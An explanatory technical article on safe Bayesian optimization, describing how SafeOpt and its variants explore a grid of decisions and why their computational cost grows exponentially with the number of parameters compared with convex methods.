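# Why grid-based safe learning scales exponentially with dimension, and how convexity avoids it

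## The safe learning problem and how its cost is counted

Safe learning means optimizing an unknown function by experiment when some experiments would do real damage. A learner tries a decision, measures how good and how safe it was, and uses the measurements to choose the next one. It must never try a decision that breaks a safety constraint, even though it does not know the constraint in advance. Doctors face this problem when they look for a helpful pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, as do engineers when they tune a robot. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the most popular method, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The resources it needs can grow steeply with the number of adjustable parameters, and some later methods avoid this growth by assuming more about the functions.

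### A drone with two gains

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used a modified SafeOpt to tune a controller on a small commercial drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The controller held the drone's position along one horizontal axis and had two gains, one multiplying the position error and the other the velocity. In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the flight received a single performance score.

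With the starting gains, (−0.4, −0.4), the drone flew badly but did not crash. Lower gains made it unstable, and positive gains were certain to crash it. The search range still included both, with 10,000 candidate combinations in which each gain lay between −0.6 and 0.1. After 30 flights, SafeOpt had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, and no flight had fallen below the safety threshold. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the measurements so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. An ordinary Bayesian optimization method would have started with (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, and those gains are unstable.

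A learner's decision space is the set of options it may try, and the dimension, d, is the number of adjustable parameters in one decision. Here d was 2, and the 10,000 combinations formed a grid with 100 values per axis. At the same resolution, a grid for three gains would have had a million points, and a grid for six would have had a trillion. In general, a grid with N values per axis has N^d points.

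### The formal problem

Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, write the general problem as follows, with x a point in d-dimensional space:

minimize f(x) subject to f_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

Both the cost f and the constraints f_i are unknown. The learner finds out about them only by trying feasible decisions, meaning decisions that satisfy every constraint, and its measurements may contain noise. It starts from one decision x₀ that it knows to be feasible. After T steps it must meet two requirements:

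P{ f(x_T) − f(x*) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − δ

P{ f_i(x_t) ≤ 0 for all i and all t from 0 to T } ≥ 1 − δ

Here x* is the best feasible decision, ε is the accuracy and δ is the risk of failure that the user accepts. The second requirement applies to the whole run. With δ = 0.1, at least nine runs in ten must finish without a violation, which is much stricter than a 90% chance of safety at each step. Usmanova and colleagues meet this requirement by dividing the risk among the steps. In their experiments, δ = 0.1 over 15 steps allowed a risk of about 0.0067 per step.

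The known starting point is necessary because the first experiment could otherwise be unsafe. In robotics, a simulation or an engineer's knowledge can often supply a starting point that is safe but performs poorly (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*).

SafeOpt uses the opposite signs. In the 2015 version, the learner maximizes a reward f and must keep that same reward above a threshold h, so −f corresponds to the cost and h − f to the constraint. The 2016 extension separates the reward from the constraint, because aggressive controller gains can track a path closely on average and still overshoot. In both versions, the guarantee concerns the best decision that the learner can reach from its start by safe steps. That decision may be worse than x*, because a region of safe decisions may lie beyond a belt of unsafe ones that no careful learner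 can cross. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still uses this formulation, with constraints on quantities such as the fraction of users whose signal quality stays above a set level.

Many methods for unknown constraints guarantee less than safety at every step. In constrained Bayesian optimization, only the final decision has to be feasible, and the search may violate constraints along the way (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*). That is reasonable in a simulation, where a crash wastes a few minutes. Other methods have a failure budget, which is a fixed number of violations allowed during the search. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) includes this budget in its problem statement. Safe learning, as the term is used here, sets the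 budget to zero.

Another group of methods bounds the average violation over a long run. Usmanova and colleagues mention advertising, where total spending has to stay within a budget and one expensive day does no harm. Such a bound is not enough for a drone, because a method whose average violation shrinks to zero over a thousand flights can still crash it on the third. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (2022) makes the same distinction, contrasting its approach with most of the literature, which allows violations during learning and studies their running total.

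### What a measurement reveals and what it costs

Optimization theorists describe a learner's access to a function as an oracle, which the learner queries at a point to get information about the function there. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Zeroth-order feedback is the function's value at the point. First-order feedback adds the gradient, the list of d slopes that gives the direction in which the function rises fastest.

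A drone flight gives zeroth-order feedback, meaning one noisy score and no information about which gain to raise. SafeOpt needs only this feedback, while the 2019 method of Usmanova and colleagues, in its main form, uses noisy values of the constraints but exact gradients of the objective. Any comparison of the two has to account for this difference, because each exact gradient gives the learner d noise-free numbers.

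*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) defines two measures of complexity for safe learning. Sample complexity is the number of measurements a method needs to reach accuracy ε, and computational complexity is the number of arithmetic operations it needs. A method can do well on one measure and very badly on the other. Chewi points out that a bound on queries doesn't limit the computation between them. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) consider it justified to leave this computation out of the count for gradient methods, because computing the gradient is usually the most computationally demanding part of a step.

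This omission matters a great deal for SafeOpt. The drone needed only 30 flights, or two and a half minutes of scored flying, but the software had to classify 10,000 gain combinations to choose each flight. A finer grid would have increased that computation without necessarily adding a flight. The 2016 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues explicitly accepts more computation in exchange for fewer experiments, on the assumption that experiments are the scarcer resource. The log-barrier method of Usmanova and colleagues, by contrast, takes simple gradient steps with no subproblem to solve, but its bound on measurements for convex problems with zeroth-order feedback grows as d²/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε⁶ alone is a million.

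### What the learner may assume

A learner cannot generalize from a few measurements without assuming something about the functions. Common assumptions are convexity, linearity and Lipschitz continuity, which differ greatly in how much a learner can infer about the rest of a function from one measurement.

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points:

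f((1−t)x + ty) ≤ (1−t)f(x) + t·f(y) for every t between 0 and 1

The function f(x) = x² equals 0 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 2, so the line joining those two points has height 2 at the midpoint, where the function is only 1. According to Chewi, convexity is valuable because it turns local information into global conclusions. If no nearby point of a convex function is better than the current one, no point anywhere is better.

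A linear constraint a·x ≤ b has d + 1 unknowns, the d entries of a and the number b. Suppose the constraint is 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 6, and the learner can measure 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6 without noise. The learner measures −6 at (0, 0), −4 at (1, 0) and −3 at (0, 1). From these three measurements, all at safe points, it can work out the whole boundary, including parts far from any point it has visited. Noise forces the learner to repeat measurements, but the number of unknowns stays at d + 1.

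The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how fast a function can change with distance:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

The function f(x) = 3x has L = 3. If a constraint function has L = 3 and its value at some point is exactly −1.5, it cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.5, so every decision that close is safe. Kim and colleagues describe this rule, with a cautious estimate in place of the exact value, as one of the two main ways to certify untried decisions. The rule is far weaker than linearity, because each measurement certifies only a small ball around the measured point, and the learner has to move and measure again to get any farther.

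SafeOpt gets its cautious estimates from a Gaussian process (GP), a probability model of an unknown function in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) states how strongly the values at two points are related, and so how smooth the modelled function is. After n measurements, collected in a list y, the model gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every point of the decision space:

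μ(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + s²I)⁻¹ k_n(x)

Here K_n is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the measured points, k_n(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured point, s² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. With the usual kernels, uncertainty is small near a measurement and grows with distance from it. The range μ(x) ± β·σ(x) is a confidence interval, and SafeOpt uses the pessimistic end of this interval to judge safety.

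For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 and chose a kernel under which changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter performance a great deal. Theory offers stricter values of β, but Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications use a constant such as 2 or 3. This often loses the formal guarantee, although the search may still be usefully cautious. They also note that the computation needed for prediction by direct methods grows with the cube of n.

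### Exponential and polynomial growth

A quantity grows exponentially with d if each extra parameter multiplies it by a roughly constant factor, and polynomially if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d. The table compares the number of points in a coarse grid, with ten values per axis, with d³, the growth rate of Usmanova and colleagues' 2019 bound on constraint measurements.

| Dimension d | Grid points, 10^d | d³ |
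|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 125 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 | 8,000 |

The last column gives a rate of growth, not a number of measurements. The full bound multiplies d³ by 1/ε², logarithmic factors, and constants that depend on the shape of the feasible region, so a grid may well be more efficient in two dimensions. But at d = 20, a computer checking a billion grid points per second would need about three thousand years for a single pass.

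In Section 5.1 of the 2019 paper, Usmanova and colleagues write that SafeOpt is "based on gridding the decision space and hence, the dependence in d is exponential". They say their own method scales better than both SafeOpt and its 2016 extension, and they attribute this to "the assumption of convexity of the cost function and the linearity of the constraints".

These are two different causes. The algorithm's designer chooses whether to use a grid, while convexity and linearity are properties of the problem. If the grid alone caused the exponential scaling, a method without one could avoid it on nonconvex problems too. If the class of functions caused it, removing the grid would not be enough. Usmanova and colleagues also don't specify what scales exponentially. Just before the claim, they count measurements and iterations, whereas a grid most directly increases the amount of arithmetic.

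In 2022 the same three researchers, now writing with Yarden As, gave a different account that does not mention a grid. They wrote that the number of measurements in safe Bayesian optimization might grow exponentially with d under most common kernels, and that the amount of computation can also grow exponentially because each round requires solving a hard nonlinear optimization problem.

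## How SafeOpt explores a grid of decisions

SafeOpt, as defined by Sui and colleagues, chooses from a finite set of decisions, D. This set can be a grid of points over a continuous space, but it can also be a list of separate items, such as films. The algorithm starts with a kernel, a Lipschitz constant L, a safety threshold h and a seed set S₀ containing at least one decision known to be safe. In each round, it updates its confidence intervals, works out which decisions are safe, chooses one of them and measures it.

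### The safe set, the maximizers and the expanders

At the start of each round, SafeOpt computes the GP's confidence interval, μ(x) ± β·σ(x), for every decision x. It intersects this interval with the earlier intervals for the same decision, so the interval can shrink but never grow. The resulting interval runs from ℓ(x) to u(x), and its width, w(x) = u(x) − ℓ(x), measures how uncertain the learner is about x. For decisions in the seed set, ℓ(x) starts at h because the learner already knows they are safe.

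If the true reward function lies inside all of these intervals, the Lipschitz rule guarantees a reward of at least ℓ(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ at any other decision x′. This gives the safe set in round t:

S_t = all x′ in D for which ℓ(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1}

SafeOpt certifies each new decision using one already in the safe set. Since ℓ(x) never decreases, a decision stays in the safe set once it enters.

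The learner could safely measure anything in S_t, but many of those measurements would be wasted. SafeOpt therefore looks at two subsets, which may overlap. The first contains the potential maximizers:

M_t = all x in S_t for which u(x) ≥ the largest ℓ(x′) in S_t

A safe decision outside M_t cannot be the best one in the safe set, because even its most optimistic value is lower than a value that another safe decision is sure to reach.

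The other subset, G_t, contains the expanders. A safe decision x is an expander if at least one decision x′ outside the safe set satisfies

u(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h

This is the safety test with the optimistic bound in place of the pessimistic one. If the reward at x turned out to be as high as u(x), the learner could certify x′ as safe.

SafeOpt then measures the decision in M_t ∪ G_t with the greatest width. Measurements in M_t narrow down where the best safe decision lies, and measurements in G_t enlarge the safe set. When no width in either subset exceeds the desired accuracy ε, the learner can stop and return the safe decision with the highest ℓ(x).

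### One round by hand

This example has ten decisions, numbered 1 to 10 and spaced one unit apart, with L = 1 and h = 0. The learner started from decision 4 and has since taken a few measurements at 3, 4 and 5. These three decisions form its safe set at the start of the round. The numbers below are invented, and the last column is hidden from the learner.

| Decision | ℓ | u | Width | Sets after this round's update | True reward |
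|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7 | 1.6 | 3.3 | none | −0.6 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | none | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | S, G | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | S, M | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | S, M | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | S, M, G | 1.6 |
| 7 | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | none | 0.7 |
| 8 | −1.4 | 2.3 | 3.7 | none | −0.1 |
| 9 | −1.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | none | 0.9 |
| 10 | −2.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 | none | 1.9 |

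The learner first updates the safe set. Decision 5 has a lower bound of 1.2, so the learner can certify every decision within a distance of 1.2 of it, which now includes decision 6. It cannot certify decision 7, which is two units away, because 1.2 − 2 is negative. The safe set becomes {3, 4, 5, 6}.

The largest lower bound in this set is 1.2. Decisions 4, 5 and 6 have upper bounds above 1.2, so they are potential maximizers. Decision 3 has an upper bound of 1.1, so it cannot be the best.

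Decision 3 is still an expander, because 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, which would be enough to certify decision 2. Decision 6 is also an expander, since 1.9 − 1 = 0.9 would certify decision 7. Decisions 4 and 5 are two units from the nearest uncertified decision, and their upper bounds are too low to certify a decision at that distance, so the only expanders here are the two ends of the safe set. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) points out that SafeOpt is particularly simple to implement in one dimension, where the safe set is always an interval and its endpoints are possible expanders. A decision farther inside can also be an expander if its upper bound is high enough.

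Decision 6 has the greatest width of the four candidates, so the learner measures it. GP-UCB, a standard Bayesian optimization method, chooses the decision with the highest upper bound, so it would have chosen decision 8, which is unsafe.

Suppose the measurement narrows the interval at 6 to 1.3–1.8 and the interval at 7 to −0.1–1.9. In the next round, decision 6 certifies decision 7, which is now the most uncertain candidate, so the learner measures it. The true reward of decision 7 is 0.7, so after enough measurements its upper bound falls below 1. Decision 7 then could not certify decision 8 even if its reward equaled that upper bound. Decision 3 stops being an expander in the same way. Exploration ends with the safe set {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, and the learner chooses decision 6.

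### Why the target is the best reachable decision

The best of the ten decisions is number 10, with a reward of 1.9, and the learner never finds it. To define what a safe learner can hope to find, Sui and colleagues use a reachability operator:

R_ε(S) = S together with all x′ in D for which f(x) − ε − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h for some x in S

This operator resembles the rule for the safe set, but it uses the true reward f(x) minus an error ε in place of the learner's current lower bound. Applying it once adds every decision that the learner could certify as safe if it knew the reward throughout S to within ε. Repeating this until nothing more is added gives the reachable set, R̄_ε(S₀).

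In the example with ε = 0, decision 4 has a true reward of 1.3, which is enough to certify decisions 3 and 5 as safe. Decision 5 then certifies 6, and 6 certifies 7. The process ends there because decision 7 has a reward of 0.7, which is too low to certify a decision at distance 1. Decisions 9 and 10 are safe but unreachable, because decision 8 is unsafe and no decision before it has a high enough reward to certify anything beyond it. SafeOpt aims for the best decision in the reachable set, which here is decision 6. With high probability, it finds a decision whose reward is within ε of that best reward, while measuring only safe decisions.

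The choice of ε affects the target as well as the accuracy. With ε = 0.4, the reward at decision 4 would count as only 0.9, and the reachable set would contain just decision 4.

The spacing of the points matters too. Decision 2 is safe and lies right next to the reachable set, but the learner cannot certify it, because the reward of 0.5 at decision 3 covers only half a unit. In general, moving from x to a neighbour at distance Δ requires

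f(x) ≥ h + ε + L·Δ

If the points were 0.1 apart and the reward fell evenly from 0.5 to 0.1 between decisions 3 and 2, the learner could reach decision 2 in short steps. On a very coarse grid, it might never leave the seed set. This is a reason to use a fine grid over a continuous space, especially if good decisions lie near the edge of the safe region. Each refinement multiplies the number of points along every axis by the same factor.

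### Several safety constraints

Berkenkamp and colleagues call their 2016 extension SafeOpt-MC, for multiple constraints. It has a performance function f and q safety functions g₁, …, g_q, each of which must stay at or above zero. Each experiment returns q + 1 noisy measurements, one of each function. Berkenkamp and colleagues model all of these functions with a single GP by adding the function's index i to the input, so the GP predicts the value of function i at decision x. The kernel can then include correlations between functions, for instance between performance and a safety measure that tends to fall as performance rises.

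The learner applies the Lipschitz test to each constraint separately, using that constraint's own lower bound ℓ_i. It then takes the intersection of the results:

S_t = all x′ that, for every i from 1 to q, satisfy ℓ_i(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ 0 for some x in S_{t−1}

The certifying decision x may differ between constraints. For example, one earlier flight might certify a gain setting for speed and another might certify it for tilt, but the setting needs both certificates.

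The potential maximizers depend only on the performance bounds, and the expanders depend only on the safety functions. A decision counts as an expander if a high value of any one safety function there could certify a new decision for that constraint. Measuring an expander may not enlarge the safe set, because the new decision must also satisfy the other constraints. Each candidate has q + 1 intervals, and the learner measures the candidate with the widest single interval. Comparing widths can be misleading if the functions have different units, so Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or the uncertainties.

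The target is now the best-performing decision that the learner can reach while certifying at every step that all constraints hold. Adding a constraint can shrink the set of reachable decisions but cannot enlarge it.

### Safety without a Lipschitz constant

Users of SafeOpt rarely know L. If they set it too high, the learner certifies very little at a time, and if they set it too low, it may try something unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore drop L from the version that they run on real hardware. A decision is then safe if it is in the seed set or if the GP's own lower bound there is high enough:

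S_t = S₀ together with all x in D for which ℓ_i(x) ≥ 0 for every i

Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that the kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness, and that users find a kernel easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant. Their version also uses each round's confidence intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones, so the safe set may shrink from one round to the next. They prove that the learner still stays safe with high probability if the confidence intervals are valid, but say it is difficult to prove that it will explore the whole reachable set.

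Sui and colleagues had already suggested something similar. They counted a decision as safe if it passed either the Lipschitz test or the direct test. They noted that in practice a user could set L to infinity, which leaves only the direct test. They describe the combined rule as expanding the safe set more aggressively, but with a weaker convergence bound.

In the worked example, both tests give the same safe set at first, because decisions 3 to 6 are exactly those with positive lower bounds. After the measurement at decision 6, the Lipschitz test certifies decision 7, but the direct test does not, because decision 7's lower bound is still −0.1. With a smoother kernel, the GP's uncertainty could be low for decisions much farther away, and the direct test might certify more than the Lipschitz test.

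Finding expanders takes more work without L. In their conference paper, Berkenkamp and colleagues add an imaginary measurement to the GP at x, with value u(x), recompute the lower bounds, and count the decisions that would become safe. Doing this for every safe decision would take a lot of computation. But only the most uncertain expander matters, so the software checks candidates in order of decreasing uncertainty and stops at the first expander. It can ignore any candidate less uncertain than the most uncertain maximizer.

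*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) leaves the variants that remove L out of its study, on the grounds that an algorithm should use a known Lipschitz bound if there is one. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes a variant called LoSBO, which uses only a known Lipschitz bound and a known limit on the noise to decide what is safe, and keeps that decision separate from the search for a good reward. In numerical experiments on synthetic functions, LoSBO performed very favourably against other SafeOpt-type algorithms. It still needs a trustworthy value of L, which the paper suggests taking from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation.

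### Why the set of decisions is finite

A controller gain can take any value in a range, so a finite set of gains is an approximation. Berkenkamp and colleagues use finite sets to keep the problem tractable, because the learner needs to quantify the safe set's size in order to expand it. On a finite set, the algorithm counts, for each safe decision, how many uncertified decisions an optimistic measurement could add. In a continuous space, the equivalent quantity would be the volume of an irregular region. They also mention that heuristic extensions to continuous spaces exist.

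The selection rule, however, only checks whether the count is above zero. If it is, the decision is an expander. The convergence proof relies on the set of decisions being finite. Each expansion of the safe set adds at least one decision, so the safe set can expand only a limited number of times. In a continuous space, it could keep growing by smaller and smaller amounts without ever being complete.

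A finite set also makes one of the theoretical assumptions easier to meet. The guarantees require the unknown function to have a bounded norm in the space of functions associated with the kernel, which roughly means that the function is no more irregular than the kernel allows. Sui and colleagues note that on a finite set this holds automatically for universal kernels, which are very flexible. The learner still needs a value for the bound to set β, and that value could be very large for a highly irregular function.

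### Tests on random functions, films and electrodes

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and with SAFE-UCB, a simple modification of GP-UCB that chooses the decision with the highest upper bound among those already certified as safe. SAFE-UCB has no expanders, so comparing it with SafeOpt helps show what expanders contribute.

The first test used 100 random functions on the unit square, divided into a grid of 50 × 50 points. The researchers drew the functions from a GP with the same type of kernel as the learner's model, and started from 100 random safe points on each function. Each run lasted 100 measurements. On average, SafeOpt got closer to the best reachable value than SAFE-UCB. In some runs, SAFE-UCB got stuck at a local optimum because it did not measure points near the boundary with low rewards, even though those measurements would have allowed it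 to reach better regions. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely measured an unsafe point, while GP-UCB measured a number of them. GP-UCB also found values above the best reachable one, because it could cross unsafe regions.

This test favours SafeOpt, as the paper acknowledges, because the functions matched the model's assumptions perfectly. It supports the theory but provides little evidence about how SafeOpt behaves when the kernel is wrong.

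The second test used MovieLens-100k, a set of film ratings by 943 people. The decisions were its 1,682 films, and a film was unsafe if the user would rate it below the average of all ratings. The researchers used the ratings of one group of users to compute 20 latent features for each film, which are numbers that summarize the patterns in how people rated it. They modelled each new user's ratings as a GP with a linear kernel, under which a rating is a weighted sum of the film's features plus noise. The learner could recommend only films that the user had rated, so that the true rating was available as feedback.

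For one user, the seed set contained only *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. SafeOpt's first four recommendations, *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all scored above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over 300 recommendations per user, SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely made unsafe recommendations, and SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of films. All three methods found a top-rated film quickly because ratings take only whole values from 1 to 5, so the test is more informative about safety than about optimization speed.

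The third test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Each decision was a pattern of electrical stimulation, described by four numbers for the electrode positions, and the reward was the resulting leg muscle activity. A response below the threshold counted as unsafe, since bad settings can cause pain and set back recovery. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 distinct configurations. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set, and their choices produced a clearly better average response than GP-UCB's. The two safe methods had very similar results, so the expanders made little difference to the average in this test.

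### Tests on the drone

Two easily confused papers by the same three researchers report flights with the Parrot drone. The conference paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, contains the two-gain test already described and has one safety condition, a minimum level of performance. The SafeOpt-MC paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, first appeared online in February 2016, and the journal *Machine Learning* published it in 2021. It repeats the two-gain test and adds the separate constraints, the theory and several new flight experiments.

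In the two-gain test, the researchers set the safety threshold slightly below the performance of the starting gains, because the learner could not have certified any neighbouring gains with a threshold equal to that performance. The first three flights used gains very close to the starting point. The learner then spread its flights more widely to expand the safe set, and finally concentrated on the area around the best gains. The 30 flights tested only 0.3% of the candidates on the uniform grid and were far from evenly spread across it. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that each iteration took much less than a second to compute on an ordinary laptop, so the experiments could run without interruption.

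The new experiments used a nonlinear controller, again with two parameters. The time constant sets how quickly the drone reacts, and the damping ratio limits oscillation. The task was to move one metre with the smallest possible tracking error. When the researchers defined safety by performance alone, the learner classified very short time constants as safe. These settings made the drone react aggressively and amplified sensor noise. The drone crashed badly, and the researchers ended the experiment.

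Tracking performance kept improving as the controller became more aggressive, then dropped abruptly when the drone crashed. This drop violated the GP's smoothness assumption, which SafeOpt's guarantee depends on, so the guarantee did not hold. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second constraint that limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second. With this constraint, the learner stopped before reaching the dangerous settings. It found that more damping allowed a slightly shorter time constant, which improved performance without violating the constraints.

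They also tuned the same two parameters for flight around a circle of one-metre radius. At one metre per second, the learner improved the tracking while keeping both the tracking error and the angular velocity within their limits. The researchers then treated the flight speed as a context, a quantity that affects the result but that the learner does not choose. The GP used data from slow flights to predict which settings would be safe at slightly higher speeds. The drone worked up to 1.8 metres per second, above which it would have exceeded the limit on tracking error.

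### Where the grid comes from

The drone parameters and the unit square are continuous spaces, and SafeOpt needed a finite set of points to stand in for them. The films and electrode configurations were finite lists from the start. This makes a large difference to how the number of decisions depends on the dimension:

| Test | Numbers describing one decision | Decisions in the set | Origin of the set |
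|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions | 2 | 2,500 | grid over a square |
| Drone gains | 2 | 10,000 | grid over a square |
| Electrode configurations | 4 | 126 | settings in the data |
| Films | 20 | 1,682 | catalogue |

The films had the most features, but there were fewer films than points in either two-dimensional grid. Even with only two values per axis, a grid over the 20 film features would have had more than a million points, most of them useless because they matched no film. Similarly, a grid with 50 values for each of the four electrode coordinates would have had 6.25 million points, whereas the experimenters had tested only 126 configurations.

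Usmanova and colleagues' statement that SafeOpt grids the decision space is therefore accurate for continuous problems, the kind their own method addresses. For a fixed list, describing each item with another feature doesn't change the number of items. The N^d growth comes from replacing a continuous space with a grid and keeping the same resolution along every axis.

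## Where the number of dimensions enters SafeOpt's cost

When SafeOpt runs on a grid, the number of dimensions, d, affects both the computation for each experiment and the theoretical upper bound on the number of experiments. The computation grows with d because the learner works with every grid point. The bound depends on the number of grid points in the reachable set and on the information gain, which depends on the kernel and would grow with d even without a grid.

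### Arithmetic and memory

In each round, SafeOpt needs a lower and an upper bound at every grid point, and a single new measurement can change all of them. After n measurements, computing the uncertainty σ(x) at one point by the direct formula takes about n² multiplications. With 30 measurements and 50 values per axis, updating the whole grid takes about 2 million multiplications for two parameters, 5.6 billion for four and 14 trillion for six.

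Finding the expanders can take far longer. A direct implementation of Sui and colleagues' pseudocode compares each decision in the safe set S with each decision in the rest of the grid, D∖S. This takes |S|·|D∖S| comparisons, where |S| is the number of decisions in S. The product is largest when half of the grid is safe. The table below shows this worst case for 50 values per axis, one unknown function, and eight bytes for each of the two bounds.

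| Dimension d | Grid points | Memory for the bounds | Comparisons per round | Time at a billion comparisons per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 40 kilobytes | 1.6 million | 0.002 seconds |
| 3 | 125,000 | 2 megabytes | 3.9 billion | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 100 megabytes | 9.8 trillion | 2.7 hours |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10^10 | 250 gigabytes | 6.1 × 10^19 | 1,900 years |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 1.6 million terabytes | 2.4 × 10^33 | 7.5 × 10^16 years |

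Separate safety constraints add to this, because each function needs its own bounds. A smaller safe set reduces the number of comparisons but doesn't change how that number grows with dimension. If only 1% of the grid is safe, the search in six dimensions still takes about 77 years.

A better program can avoid most of the comparisons by concentrating on the edge of the safe set, because expanders lie near uncertified decisions. That works well in two dimensions, where only 8% of the points in a 50 × 50 square lie on its edge. In ten dimensions, a third of the points in a cube with 50 values per side lie on its surface. Even a single pass over that grid would cover nearly 10^17 points.

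The version of SafeOpt without a Lipschitz constant takes more computation, because testing each possible expander means updating the GP. Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, timed this version on an industrial motion stage with four controller gains. Each measurement lasted 1.2 seconds. The early rounds took around 10 seconds each, but the time per round rose to 20 minutes, and the researchers stopped the run after 50 rounds and about four hours. A version without a grid completed 100 rounds in 37 minutes.

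The search for expanders took most of the time in both versions. It slowed during the run because each new measurement made the GP larger, and the grid version had to repeat the GP calculation at every safe grid point. On this machine, the computation for one round eventually took a thousand times as long as the measurement.

### Why a coarser grid does not solve the problem

Using fewer values per axis would reduce all of these requirements. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (2022) mentions a coarse grid as one way to limit the number of uncertified points the learner has to check. In a simulation with three gains, Zagorowska and colleagues used grids of at most 2,500 points, or fewer than 14 values per axis.

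SafeOpt has to cross the grid in safe steps, and the Lipschitz rule limits each step from a decision with lower bound ℓ to a distance of (ℓ − h)/L. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, L is 5, and ℓ is 0.1 above the threshold h, the grid spacing can be at most 0.02, which requires 51 values per axis.

In general, if the margin ℓ − h is m, the grid needs roughly (L/m)^d points. Halving the margin multiplies the number of points by 2^d, which is 4 in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten. Small margins are hard to avoid because the margin shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe region, and it may also be small at the start, as it was for the drone.

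If the spacing stays fixed as d grows, the final answer also becomes less accurate, even though the grid has many more points. With spacing Δ, the centre of a grid cell is Δ√d/2 away from the nearest grid point. With 50 values per axis, the spacing is 0.02, and that distance is 0.014 in two dimensions and 0.032 in ten. If L = 5, the best grid point could be worse than the best nearby decision by 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.16 in ten.

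Without the Lipschitz constant, the kernel's length-scale limits the grid spacing in a similar way. The length-scale is roughly the distance over which function values stay strongly related. Berkenkamp and colleagues gave both drone gains a length-scale of 0.05, and their grid had a spacing of about 0.007. Suppose one noise-free measurement is made under their kernel, with β = 2 and the threshold at the model's prior mean. The measured value must be about 0.46 prior standard deviations above the threshold to certify a neighbour 0.007 away. For a neighbour 0.05 away, it must be 3.6 standard deviations above, which would very rarely happen under the model. Even a grid with a spacing of 0.05, which is too coarse to be useful, would have 15 values per axis and 11 million points for six gains.

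### The size of the reachable set

The number of experiments is a separate matter. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt reaches its target to within ε after at most t* measurements, where t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

t* / (β²·γ) ≥ C·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

The constant C equals 8/log(1 + 1/s²), where s² is the noise variance. β is the confidence multiplier (Sui and colleagues write β for what is β² here), and γ is the information gain from t* measurements. The factor |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of decisions in the reachable set with no allowance for error.

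This factor comes from how the proof divides a run into stages. During a stage, the safe set stays the same and the learner keeps measuring the widest candidate. The squared widths of the measured decisions add up to at most C·β²·γ. The largest width cannot increase during a stage, so it must fall to ε within about C·β²·γ/ε² measurements. By then, either the safe set has expanded and a new stage has begun, or the learner has certified everything it can reach at accuracy ε. Each expansion adds at least one decision, so a run has at most |R̄₀(S₀)| expansions and one final stage.

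An expansion can add just one decision, as when decision 7 entered the safe set alone in the ten-decision example. But the proof allows for the worst case, in which every expansion adds only one decision and every stage uses its full quota of measurements.

This bound is pessimistic. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ε = 0.1, β = 2 and γ = 10, each stage may take about 6,900 measurements. If half of a 50 × 50 grid is reachable, the bound is 8.7 million measurements. Sui and colleagues took 100 measurements per run in their tests on such a grid.

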